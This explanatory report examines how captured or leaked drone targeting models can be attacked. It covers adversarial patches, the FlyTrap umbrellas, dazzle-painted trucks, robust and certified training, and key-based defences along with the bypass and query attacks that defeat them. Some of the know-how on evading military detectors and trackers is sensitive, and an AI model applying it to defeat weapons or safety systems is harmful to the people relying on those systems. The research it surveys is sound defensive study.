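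The published cases also can't show how often a lost drone yields a readable model. That would require knowing how many computers each side recovered and how many of those it couldn't read, and failures are seldom reported. To show that a captured model had led to a working countermeasure, an outsider would need the drone's hit rates before and after the capture, against similar targets and in similar weather. The drone's owner is the most likely to have those figures, but has little reason to publish them if the hit rates have fallen.

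## What knowing the model is worth to an attacker, and how far a model can withstand it

No public case shows a captured model leading to a countermeasure in the field, so the best evidence of what a captor gains comes from experiments. Researchers attack the same model with and without access to its weights and compare how often it fails. The difference is a rough measure of how much secrecy protects the model. Results vary widely, from one experiment in which secrecy hardly helped to another in which it stopped most of the attacks.

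### Why attacks transfer

An attack built on a substitute model often transfers to the real one, because the two models have learned from similar pictures. Suppose two teams in different countries each train a detector on photographs of army trucks. In both collections, most trucks are dark green, stand on roads and have a row of black wheels under a box. Each detector learns to rely on the features that best separate trucks from everything else. These features will be largely the same for both teams, so a disguise that hides them will make both detectors less accurate.

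Some of the shared features mean nothing to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered pictures too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that a model classified, say, a dog as a cat. They then trained a new model on the altered pictures, labelled with the wrong answers. The labels would have looked wrong to a person, yet the new model recognised cats and dogs in ordinary pictures far more often than chance. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about how cats differ from dogs in photographs. Other networks trained on ordinary pictures tend to learn the same faint patterns, so an attack that adds them can fool those networks too.

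An attack can also exploit quirks of the model it was designed for, and such an attack doesn't transfer to other models. How much an attacker loses by not having the real model depends on which kind of weakness the attack uses.

### RAND's tests with and without the model

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied how much knowing a model helps an attacker for the US Department of Defense in 2022. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. The classifier got 73 per cent of normal pictures right. The researchers then attacked it five times, giving the attacker different information each time.

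| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Even the attacker who knew nothing made the classifier almost useless, since guessing among ten categories would give 10 per cent accuracy. The best-informed attacker cut accuracy by 65 percentage points, and keeping everything secret reduced that loss by only 10 points. An attacker who already had the training data and the architecture could use the weights to cut accuracy by only two more points.

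The experiment probably understates the value of secrecy to an army. The uninformed attacker's own pictures came from the same very uniform collection, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may explain why its attacks worked so well. When they blurred those pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose slightly, to 20 per cent. The attacker could also change every pixel, and it used a quick, one-step attack, which exploits the weights less fully than a slower method would.

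In the same study, the researchers tested spare models that could replace a stolen one. They divided the training data among three models, which scored 10 to 12 per cent under a black-box attack, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all of it. The spares were weaker because each had seen only a third of the data. An army could train every spare on all its data, but the spares would then be more alike, and attacks would transfer between them more easily. Scrambling the pixels before they reached the network, a simple technique related to the key-based defences, made the attacks much less effective but lowered normal accuracy by about 20 per cent.

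Even an attacker with full knowledge of the model had trouble outdoors. In one study, researchers designed patches against three vehicle detectors, printed them, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. Adding the patches digitally to pictures cut detection almost to zero. The printed patches confused the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against surveillance from much farther away.

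The RAND team also calculated that, with a camera taking 30 frames a second, a patch that worked in 99 per cent of frames would still let the detector identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

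RAND considered surveillance aircraft looking for a valuable target, but an attack drone flies right up to the vehicle. At 60 kilometres an hour, it covers the last 30 metres in under two seconds. A patch that works only at this distance would not hide the vehicle while the drone was searching for it. The patch might make the drone lose its target just before impact, but by then the drone's momentum would carry it most of the way. Large, simple shapes stay visible from farther away than fine patterns, so an army would do better with a coarse disguise, even if it fooled the model less thoroughly.

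Crude methods also worked well in RAND's audio tests. A system that identified speakers of Mandarin got 82 per cent right on clean recordings. A sophisticated attack reduced this to 70 per cent, but adding static reduced it to 56 per cent, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair because the sophisticated attack was designed for use against transcription software. Still, an enemy who can get such results by degrading the signal may have little need to study the model. Zhang and colleagues concluded that sophisticated attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply, because cheaper and more practical deceptions usually exist.

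### Tracking drones and the FlyTrap umbrella

Secrecy made a much bigger difference in a more recent experiment on drones that follow people. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas that make such a drone misjudge its distance and fly closer, until someone can catch it in a net or it crashes. They designed patterns against each of four openly available trackers and tested every pattern on all four. They scored each pattern by the share of video frames in which it worked, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of success.

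The strongest patterns scored 53.6 per cent on the tracker they targeted and 4.0 per cent on the others. Plainer patterns scored 33.9 and 13.1 per cent. Knowing the tracker multiplied the score by about 13 for the strongest patterns and by 2.6 for the plainer ones. Xie and colleagues noticed that one of the plainer patterns looked like a standing person, which may be why it worked on several trackers. The strongest patterns seem to have relied more on the quirks of a single network.

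In physical trials with a known tracker, the strongest patterns brought the drone within half a metre every time, while the plainer ones never did. The trials were somewhat artificial because a person carried the drone forward along the ground to imitate how it would have flown.

The researchers then tried their umbrellas on three consumer drones whose software they had not seen. Only the umbrella with the human-like shape worked, but it worked on all three. In ten flights with each drone, it drew the DJI Mini 4 Pro within range of a net gun six times, and made the DJI Neo crash six times and the HoverAir X1 eight times. Keeping the software secret stopped most of the umbrellas from working, but an attacker who can try several needs only one that works. Military.com's *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* reports that DJI confirmed receiving the findings but declined to comment on the uses described,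 since it doesn't intend its products for military purposes.

The experiment matters for weapons, even though drawing an attack drone closer would not protect its target, because terminal guidance relies on similar trackers. The difference between 53.6 and 4.0 per cent is also an estimate of what a captor could gain. The experiment helps explain why RAND's result looks so different. RAND's attack exploited weaknesses shared by nearly all networks trained on the same small pictures, while the best FlyTrap patterns exploited weaknesses of one tracker. A captor can look for both kinds, but an enemy without the model is mostly limited to shared weaknesses.

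### Russia's striped trucks

Soldiers can also try a disguise without a model to test it on. In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with bold black-and-white patterns began to appear online. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks painted with either zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls, which cover nearly the whole vehicle, including the tyres. Ukraine had recently stepped up its attacks on Russian supply routes with drones such as the Hornet. The Russians reportedly still lacked the Hornet's software that month, and the variety of patterns suggests that they were experimenting.

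Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Radio Free Europe in Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* that painting zebra stripes on the vehicles pushes them "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the pictures the model learned from. A network learns to link certain colours, textures and shapes with the label "truck", and nobody can be sure what it will do with a truck that lacks them. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy added that models also learn to recognise the camouflage and markings that Russian vehicles often share.

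Humphreys doesn't expect any particular pattern to work for long. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from his own Radionavigation Lab, quotes him as saying that developers would need to retrain the model on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the paint and start the cycle again. Ukraine's defence innovation agency, Brave1, said that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers were adapting.

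Others doubt that the stripes work at all. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, reports two objections from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express: First World War navies used such patterns to make a ship's speed, distance and course hard to judge, but a modern network doesn't rely on these to recognise a truck, and thermal cameras don't register the paint. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) cites a Russian military blogger who also thought the patterns unlikely to affect modern algorithms. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, a Ukrainian drone commander, promised that Ukrainian forces would hit the striped vehicles.

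Kolesnyk had good reason to sound confident whatever the truth was, and the blogger was guessing. The objection about thermal cameras is stronger, but it applies only to drones that carry them. Human operators may matter more, because Brave1 says a person always authorises a strike, and people can see a striped truck more easily than a green one. Newdick points out that the paint is therefore useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking, and that developers could train a drone to target the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Nobody has published hit rates for striped and plain trucks on the same roads, so it is unclear whether the paint protects trucks or endangers them.

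A captured model would help an army find a paint pattern that makes its trucks harder for the model to detect. Suppose that one pattern in 20 greatly reduces detection. An army that paints trucks in two patterns has about a 10 per cent chance of including a good one, and may not recognise it. With the captured model, engineers could test 100 patterns on photographs and have a 99 per cent chance of including a good one, if the patterns are different enough. They would also know which one it was before painting any trucks.

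### Training a model that the enemy may know

The most direct answer to capture is a model that works even when the enemy knows everything about it, though the enemy could still copy it. The standard method is adversarial training, which attacks the model while it is learning. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave it its usual form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

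min over θ of E[ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(h(x + r, θ), y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label, h is the network with weights θ, and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The inner part searches for the alteration r, within the limit ε, that makes L largest. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case error, averaged (E) over the training pictures. Because the search for r uses the current weights, the network is trained on Kerckhoffs's assumption that the enemy knows the system.

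Nobody can find the worst r exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it in several small steps. It then updates the weights on the altered picture and moves on to the next picture. Each small step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten of them takes about 11 times as long.

Defences have improved steadily but slowly. In tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker can usually change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3 per cent. Ordinary networks can classify over 99 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly but almost none under such an attack. The 2017 paper reported 87 per cent on unaltered pictures and 46 per cent under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, published in 2024 by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, reported about 94 and 74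 per cent. It predicted that with larger models and more data, accuracy under attack would rise but level off near 90 per cent. People also scored about 90 per cent on the attacked pictures, partly because some alterations make the object look like something else even to a human.

So a leading robust model of 2024 still failed on about a quarter of pictures after changes that a person would barely notice. It also made more mistakes on ordinary pictures, which an army would pay for on every sortie. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many targets carry a countermeasure. If a share q of them does, and the benchmark figures applied in the field, the robust model would recognise

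0.94(1 − q) + 0.74q

of all targets, and the ordinary one 0.99(1 − q). The robust model is better once q exceeds about 6 per cent. Before any capture, when few disguises are likely to work, the ordinary model might be the better choice. After a capture the enemy could put a good disguise on most of its trucks, and the robust model would then be far better.

A robust model on a drone might also fall short of these figures. Robust training generally works best with large networks, which an onboard computer may be too slow to run. Researchers have done most of this work on classifiers, and Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training or certified defence designed for the kind of tracker they attacked.

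### Certified robustness

Testing can only show that a model withstood the attacks someone tried. Certified robustness is a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the model's answer. The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The computer makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs them through the network and gives the most common answer.

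If the noise has strength σ, the most common answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, then no alteration shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the result. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to all the colour values, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90 to 10 per cent, R is about 0.64. The proof works because a small alteration moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a clear majority can't become a minority, whatever the enemy knows about the network.

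More noise allows a larger R but makes the picture harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct answer for 49 per cent of pictures against alterations of length 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). At the time, the best ordinary models got about 90 per cent of unaltered pictures right.

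The proof also needs a lot of computing. Cohen and colleagues ran their model on 100,000 noisy copies of a single picture to certify it. A drone that handles 20 frames a second could process only a few copies of each frame, and a vote among so few gives little assurance.

### Why small alterations say little about paint, nets and decoys

These results cover only alterations far smaller than an army can make with paint. Suppose a dark green truck fills 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph, and its crew paints half of it white. On a scale from 0 to 1, this changes each colour value in the painted area by about 0.7, while the limit in the CIFAR-10 tests is about 0.03. Smoothing measures an alteration by its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here the length is about 43, some 86 times the 0.5 in the ImageNet results, so the guarantee, though still true,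 doesn't cover the painted truck.

Researchers chose small limits because everyone agrees that a tiny alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, so any change in the model's answer is a mistake. Paint can meet that standard too, since a striped truck is still a truck, but nobody has a simple formula for every way that a crew might paint one. Nets are harder to handle because they hide parts of the vehicle, and no training can recover what isn't in the picture. If a model labels a convincing inflatable tank as a tank, the label fits the picture, but the drone still wastes its warhead. RAND's experiments did not include decoys.

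Robust training might still help with paint, because it makes a network rely less on faint patterns and more on large shapes. Engineers can also replace the small limit in the formula with a set of realistic disguises and train the model on the ones that fool it most. RAND tried something similar with radar pictures. Small metal reflectors on top of vehicles lowered a detector's score from 57 to 32 per cent, and retraining on pictures with reflectors brought it back to 56. RAND added the reflectors by computer simulation, but the result suggests that a detector can learn to handle a disguise its developers know about.

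Retraining for every possible disguise is much harder. Newdick recalls that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, warned that programmers could spend enormous effort on one pattern and gain very little once a new one appeared. She was discussing the tyres that Russia had laid on its bombers' wings, another cheap trick that gave image-recognition models trouble. Retraining can also endanger civilians. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24, in a report that Modern Ghana republished, that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag things that resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

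A benchmark score can help engineers choose between training methods, but it can't replace outdoor tests by a team that has paint, nets and the model's weights.

### Checks across several sensors

A thermal camera detects a truck's heat, which painted stripes do little to change. To hide from both an ordinary camera and a thermal one, a vehicle needs two disguises that work together, and to hide from radar as well it needs three. The protection from combining sensors survives capture unusually well, because an enemy who learns from the wreckage which sensors the drone carries still has to hide the engine's heat. Nick Reynolds of RUSI told France 24 that much would depend on how a drone combines its cameras, and on whether the Russians add thermal camouflage to the paint.

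How the drone combines its sensors matters as much as how many it has. Suppose the ordinary camera misses a striped truck 60 per cent of the time and the thermal camera misses it 20 per cent of the time. Suppose also that each camera mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one 5 per cent of the time, and that their errors are unrelated.

| Rule for attacking | Striped trucks missed | Civilian vehicles mistaken |
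|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera alone | 60% | 5% |
| Either sensor reports a target | 12% | 9.75% |
| Both sensors report a target | 68% | 0.25% |

Attacking when either sensor reports a target defeats most of the disguise but nearly doubles the danger to civilians. Requiring both sensors to agree protects civilians far better, but lets the enemy escape by fooling whichever sensor is easier to fool. If a person confirms each target, attacking on either sensor's report may be acceptable, because the person can reject many of the mistakes. A drone that chooses its own targets has no such safeguard, so requiring agreement is much easier to justify, even though more trucks get away.

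Errors from different sensors are also usually related. Zhang and colleagues examined the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing, and two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. The researchers recommend that a system keep tracking an object even when its label changes. A drone would then keep following a warm, moving, truck-sized object along a road even if the label from its camera changed from truck to building between frames.

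Checks that use only one camera are weaker against an enemy who knows about them. Xie and colleagues tested a program that raises an alarm when a tracked object moves or changes size in an unnatural way. It detected their ordinary umbrella patterns 60.7 per cent of the time, but only 2.8 per cent after they redesigned the patterns to avoid it. A second program, which also compared the tracker's output with a detector's and with the person's pose, raised an alarm 66.3 per cent of the time for a plain umbrella and 52.4 per cent for the redesigned patterns. If the drone carries such a program, the captor gets it along with the model and can look for a disguise that defeats both.

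Extra sensors have mostly practical drawbacks. A thermal camera adds weight and cost to a drone that may fly only once, and the onboard computer has to process a second stream of pictures. A cheaper measure from the RAND study uses the existing hardware to run the detector on the same picture at several magnifications and compare the results, since patches tend to work only at certain sizes. This should help against fine printed patterns, but it would probably do much less against a truck with metre-wide stripes from bumper to bumper.

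## Defences that confine secrecy to a small key

Key-based defences make a model's behaviour depend on a small secret, like a cipher key, so that attacks built without the secret fail even if the attacker has the weights. Engineers can try this instead of training a model to withstand an enemy who knows everything about it.

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, cited Kerckhoffs and proposed putting a keyed step in front of the network. Their version rearranges all the pixels of a picture in an order that the key determines. The network is trained on pictures in this order and so can classify them, while an attacker who doesn't know the order can't tell which pixels to alter. Taran and colleagues tested the method only on small greyscale pictures of digits and clothing. Accuracy falls more on colour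 photographs, because scattering the pixels destroys the shapes in them. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, found that networks using the method correctly classified only 65 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures and 10 per cent of ImageNet pictures that no attacker had altered, compared with 95 and 74 per cent for ordinary networks.

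### Scrambling a picture block by block

AprilPyone and Kiya's own method keeps the scrambling local. A program cuts the picture into square blocks of M by M pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a block holds p = 3M² numbers. The program makes the same keyed change to the numbers in every block and leaves the blocks themselves where they were. A truck's wheels are still below its cab, although the detail inside each block is garbled. The researchers tried three kinds of change:

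- Pixel Shuffling puts the p numbers in a new order, which the key determines.
- Bit Flipping replaces half of the numbers with their negatives, so that a value v becomes 255 − v. The key determines which half.
- FFX Encryption also changes half of the numbers, but looks up each replacement in a table that a cipher has produced from a password.

The network trains on pictures transformed with one key. In use, the computer transforms each new picture with the same key before the network receives it, which takes almost no time.

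AprilPyone and Kiya assumed that the attacker has the weights and knows the algorithm but lacks the key. They also assumed the attacker can't see the model's outputs when it runs with the right key. In most of their tests, the attacker ran standard attacks with a guessed key.

In 2020, a model keyed with FFX Encryption and 4×4 blocks recognised 92.30 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 91.48 per cent under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the usual limit. An adversarially trained model scored 83.80 and 46.44 per cent in the same comparison. On ImageNet, the keyed model scored 72.18 per cent on unaltered pictures and 71.43 per cent under attack. These results were far better than years of work on robust training had achieved, but they did not hold up, because researchers soon found ways to attack such models without the key.

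### Why counting keys overstates the security

A block of p numbers has p! possible shufflings. Bit Flipping changes exactly half of the numbers, so it has

p! / ((p/2)!)²

possible patterns. For 2×2 blocks, p is 12. That gives 12! or 479,001,600 shufflings, about 2²⁹, but only 924 flipping patterns, which a computer could try in minutes. For 4×4 blocks, p is 48, and there are 48! or about 2²⁰³ shufflings, far more than the 2¹²⁸ keys of a common cipher. Bit Flipping has about 2⁴⁵ patterns, or 32 trillion. FFX Encryption has no more than that, since AprilPyone and Kiya found that an attacker could assume any password.

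Larger blocks were less safe in AprilPyone and Kiya's results for Bit Flipping on CIFAR-10, though by this count they should be safer. The last column gives the share of correctly recognised pictures that the model got wrong under a standard attack using the weights and a guessed key.

| Block size | Possible keys | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 924 | 95.32% | 9.62% |
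| 4×4 | about 2⁴⁵ | 93.41% | 4.64% |
| 8×8 | about 2¹⁸⁸ | 91.54% | 84.34% |
| 16×16 | about 2⁷⁶³ | 92.68% | 98.98% |

An attack built with a wrong key worked almost every time, so the attacker didn't need to guess the right one out of 2⁷⁶³, which would be infeasible. The network had probably learned to process images in much the same way whichever values the key flipped, so the key made little difference to its weaknesses.

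A nearly correct key may also be good enough for an attacker. In a sound cipher, one wrong bit in the key turns the whole message into nonsense, so an almost correct guess looks no better than any other. A keyed image defence can't work like that, because the network has to find patterns in the scrambled picture. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes strong ciphers such as AES from the "perceptual" encryption behind these defences. A perceptually encrypted picture is still a picture, and its owner can decrypt it even after someone has added noise to it. This tolerance makes it useful for machine learning, but also helps anyone who has most of the key.

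If a guessed Bit Flipping key for 4×4 blocks worked well enough with at least 40 of its 48 values correct, about 117 million of the 32 trillion possible keys would work. One random guess in 275,000 would then succeed, and the key would provide about 18 bits of security instead of 45.

The attacker can do better than guess at random, because the model's accuracy tends to rise as the guessed key gets closer to the right one. AprilPyone and Kiya tested a search guided by accuracy. Against Bit Flipping with 4×4 blocks, attacks using the resulting key succeeded 77.76 per cent of the time, after at most about 11,000 small changes to the guess. The same search failed against Pixel Shuffling and FFX Encryption, where under 4 per cent of attacks succeeded. The researchers noted in defence of their method that only someone with the model's weights can run the search, but an attacker who captures a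 drone has those weights.

More recent work has found the same weakness in a key that came from hardware. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes an attack on a scheme that derives its key from tiny manufacturing differences in a chip and uses it to swap columns of a network's weights. The attackers recovered the key one bit at a time from slight improvements in accuracy, in a couple of minutes and without having to touch the circuit that produced it. The effort grows in proportion to the key's length, so doubling the key from 128 to 256 bits only doubles the effort, whereas with a sound cipher it would multiply the effort by 2¹²⁸.

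Some researchers have become more cautious about such counts. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) describes using a key to rearrange the channels in a network's layers, which is meant to hinder targeted tampering with the weights. A layer with 64 channels has over 10⁸⁹ possible arrangements. The paper claims only to make attacks harder, not to provide cryptographic secrecy, because statistics stored with the network may reveal roughly which channels belong together.

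### Attacks that do without the key

The attack that did most to discredit the 2020 defence worked without finding the key. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) gave their attacker the weights and the training pictures and trained a substitute for the keyed step. The substitute only had to turn pictures into something the network could classify, even if it scrambled them differently from the original. Attacks designed through this substitute reduced the accuracy of a model with Pixel Shuffling from 96.98 per cent to zero, despite the 2²⁰³ possible keys.

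Taran and colleagues had foreseen the danger in 2018, when they assumed that no attacker could train a good enough "bypass" system. The designers of the 2020 defence accepted the result. Two of them wrote in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) that "carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass the previous defense".

Rusu and colleagues also proposed a defence called LINAC, which has a 64-bit key. It trains a very small network to redraw each picture, starting from numbers set by the key, and passes that network's internal values to the classifier. With the right key, the classifier recognised 93 per cent of pictures. Guessing the key did not work, as 100,000 random keys averaged about 30 per cent and the best reached 57. The bypass attack still cut accuracy to 35 per cent. LINAC held up better than Pixel Shuffling,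 but it needs as much computation for one tiny picture as a very large classifier does, which is too much for a cheap drone that handles 20 frames a second.

The bypass helps a captor copy a model as well as counter it. With the trained substitute in place of the keyed step, LINAC's classifier recognised 95.35 per cent of ordinary pictures, slightly more than it did with the real key. A captor who had the weights but no key could therefore use a keyed detector in its own drones. Rusu's attacker had the original training pictures, which a captor would lack, but the captor's own photographs of vehicles would probably be good enough.

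An attacker may need neither the key nor the weights. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) tested a keyed network that recognised 97.69 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. It kept at least 93 per cent accuracy against attacks that used the weights but not the key. An attack that only submitted pictures and observed the answers reduced its accuracy to 0.43 per cent. The running system applies the right key to every picture it receives, so the attacker doesn't need to know the key. A captured drone's computer would do the same if it still worked.

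Iijima and colleagues' remedy is to train four networks with four different keys and average the answers of three or all four of them, chosen at random for each picture. This raised accuracy under the combined attacks to 76.29 per cent. Without the random choice, the four networks together reached only 1.54 per cent, so the protection came more from the random choice than from the number of keys. But with only five possible selections, a captor could remove much of the randomness by submitting the same picture many times and averaging the answers. The standard attack in their test doesn't do this. The drone would also have to run three or four networks on every frame.

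AI-Guardian, which its designers presented at a leading security conference in 2023, was broken even more quickly. It has three secrets: a mask that covers certain pixels, a pattern that fills the covered area, and a reordering of the labels. The network learns to output the reordered labels when the pattern is present, and the system then restores the original order. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, attacked it using the network's weights and queries to the protected system. He recovered all three secrets perfectly in tests on 100 models. The designers had claimed 98 per cent accuracy under attack on handwritten digits, and his attack reduced it to 8 per cent.

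AI-Guardian's designers had argued that its secrets were safe because they stayed on a server. Carlini objected that the designers had never tried to extract the secrets through queries, although the whole defence depended on this being hard. They also hadn't defined the set of possible keys, so nobody could work out how hard a key would be to guess. Carlini had the language model GPT-4 write all the code for his attack. He thought he could have written it faster himself, but models have improved so much since 2023 that a captor could expect much more help.

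### Keyed alarms

Some keyed defences raise an alarm when a picture looks tampered with, without changing the classifier's answer. The Taboo Trap, by Shumailov and colleagues, monitors activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of a network to the next. Engineers choose limits for some of these numbers and retrain the network until ordinary pictures rarely exceed them. An altered picture often pushes an activation over its limit, which sets off the alarm. The key is the choice of activations and limits. Checking them takes almost no computation, so the method suits a small onboard computer.

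The method detects crude attacks much better than careful ones. With false alarms below 1 per cent, a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 detected 92 per cent of the altered pictures that fooled it from a strong version of a simple one-step attack. It detected at most 5 per cent of those from DeepFool, which looks for the smallest alteration that works. Shumailov and colleagues designed the Taboo Trap for low-effort attacks on a large scale, and they propose changing the key if an attacker learns the limits. A manufacturer might, for example, use different keys in its consumer and industrial products. Each new key requires retraining the network. Sitatapatra, a later method from some of the same researchers, uses keys to make networks differ from one another.

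A detector from Fujitsu makes the key much easier to change. The key is one random bit for each colour value in the picture (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026, *Provable Adversarial Detection*). Each bit determines whether the program rounds that value up or down to a neighbouring prime number, so 38 becomes either 41 or 37. The detector then compares the picture's closest matches among stored reference pictures, both by the network's internal description of them and by the rounded values. An attack tends to change the internal description a lot and the rounded picture very little, and the detector looks for this mismatch. Kaul and colleagues prove that the mismatch must appear under certain assumptions, and they test the detector against attackers who know everything except the bits.

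The main network never sees the rounded pictures, so an engineer could change the bits without retraining it and would need to update only the reference set and a small classifier. But the drone would have to carry the reference pictures. At the finer of the rounding scales the researchers discuss, rounding changes each colour value by less than one step in 255, so a captor would find nearly perfect copies of the originals. An army that wanted to hide its sources would have to build the reference set from footage it didn't mind a captor seeing.

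An alarm also has limited value to a one-way weapon. If a disguised truck sets it off, the alarm indicates that the detector is unreliable but doesn't identify the object as a truck. A drone with a working link can refer the decision to its pilot. Without a link, it can hold its fire, which may protect a civilian vehicle but also lets a disguised truck avoid attack.

### The key on board

A drone that attacks without a link must carry the key to transform every frame, so a captor who can read its weights can usually read the key too. AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker has the weights but not the key, which fits a leak from a contractor who received only the model file but doesn't fit the capture of a drone. Taran and colleagues wrote that anyone who saw the output of the keyed step could easily discover the key, and they assumed that the system would run on protected servers or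 special chips. An ordinary commercial board keeps that output in the same memory as everything else.

A crew could load the key just before launch. This would protect drones that the enemy takes from a depot, but not a drone that has flown and failed to explode.

Erasing the key after a crash would achieve little unless the drone also erased the weights, since the bypass attack works from the weights. An army that can rely on its drones' hardware to erase both gets the same protection from an ordinary encrypted model, without losing accuracy or retraining for each new key.

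Ordinary encryption can't make one drone's model behave differently from another's, so reading the weights from one drone still exposes every drone that shares them. The one remaining potential advantage of keyed defences is that losing a drone and its key might not endanger the rest.

### What a keyed fleet would need

*Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) proposes giving each phone or vehicle its own key and its own model, so that an attack developed on a captured device shouldn't work on the others. A fleet of drones could meet Kerckhoffs's standard this way only if a disguise that fools a model with one key doesn't fool models with other keys, and if the army can afford the keys.

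The evidence on whether attacks carry over from one model to another is mixed. AprilPyone and Kiya found that between 1 and 7 per cent of attacks built on a model with one key succeeded against a model with another. When Rusu and colleagues attacked LINAC using ten models with other keys, it kept 76 per cent accuracy. But attacks built on a single adversarially trained network with no key reduced its accuracy to 39 per cent. Changing the key seems to protect against attacks that exploit the quirks of one model, but much less against those that exploit weaknesses shared by most networks.

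Paint may belong to the second kind. If the truck that fills 50 by 50 pixels is seven metres long, a stripe one metre wide is about seven pixels across, nearly the width of two 4×4 blocks. Pixel Shuffling only moves values within a block, so all-white and all-black blocks look the same under any key, and the network receives the stripes intact. It might still react to them differently under different keys, but these experiments don't show whether it does, because they used only small alterations. MaungMaung and colleagues left patches for later work.

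The computing time for a new key depends on how much of the network has to be retrained. Retraining a whole ImageNet model took MaungMaung and colleagues about 900 minutes on four data-centre processors, or 60 processor-hours. At that rate, separate keys for 50,000 drones, roughly the number of guidance modules that NORDA Dynamics had supplied, would take three million processor-hours, or 125 days on 1,000 processors. A compact detector would train faster, but engineers would also have to check that each of the 50,000 models still recognised tanks and didn't mistake civilian cars for them.

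Retraining with less computation has so far produced weaker models. MaungMaung and colleagues also tried LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, and needed 20 processor-hours. Attackers who trained their own version with a guessed key reduced these models' accuracy to between 51.56 and 0.73 per cent, depending on the block size, while the fully retrained models kept about 80 per cent. In their other 2023 paper, they retrained only the first and last layers, in a single pass through the training pictures. Accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped from 80 to 72 per cent. The model then resisted most attacks, but only if the attacker didn't have those two layers, and a captor would find both on the drone.

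As a compromise, an army could give each batch of 500 drones its own key. For 50,000 drones, this would take 100 models and 6,000 processor-hours, or six hours on 1,000 processors. If an enemy could read one captured drone, up to 499 others would be exposed instead of 49,999. Using a new key for each mission would limit the damage in a similar way, but the army would need enough models ready, because every new key in these schemes requires new weights.

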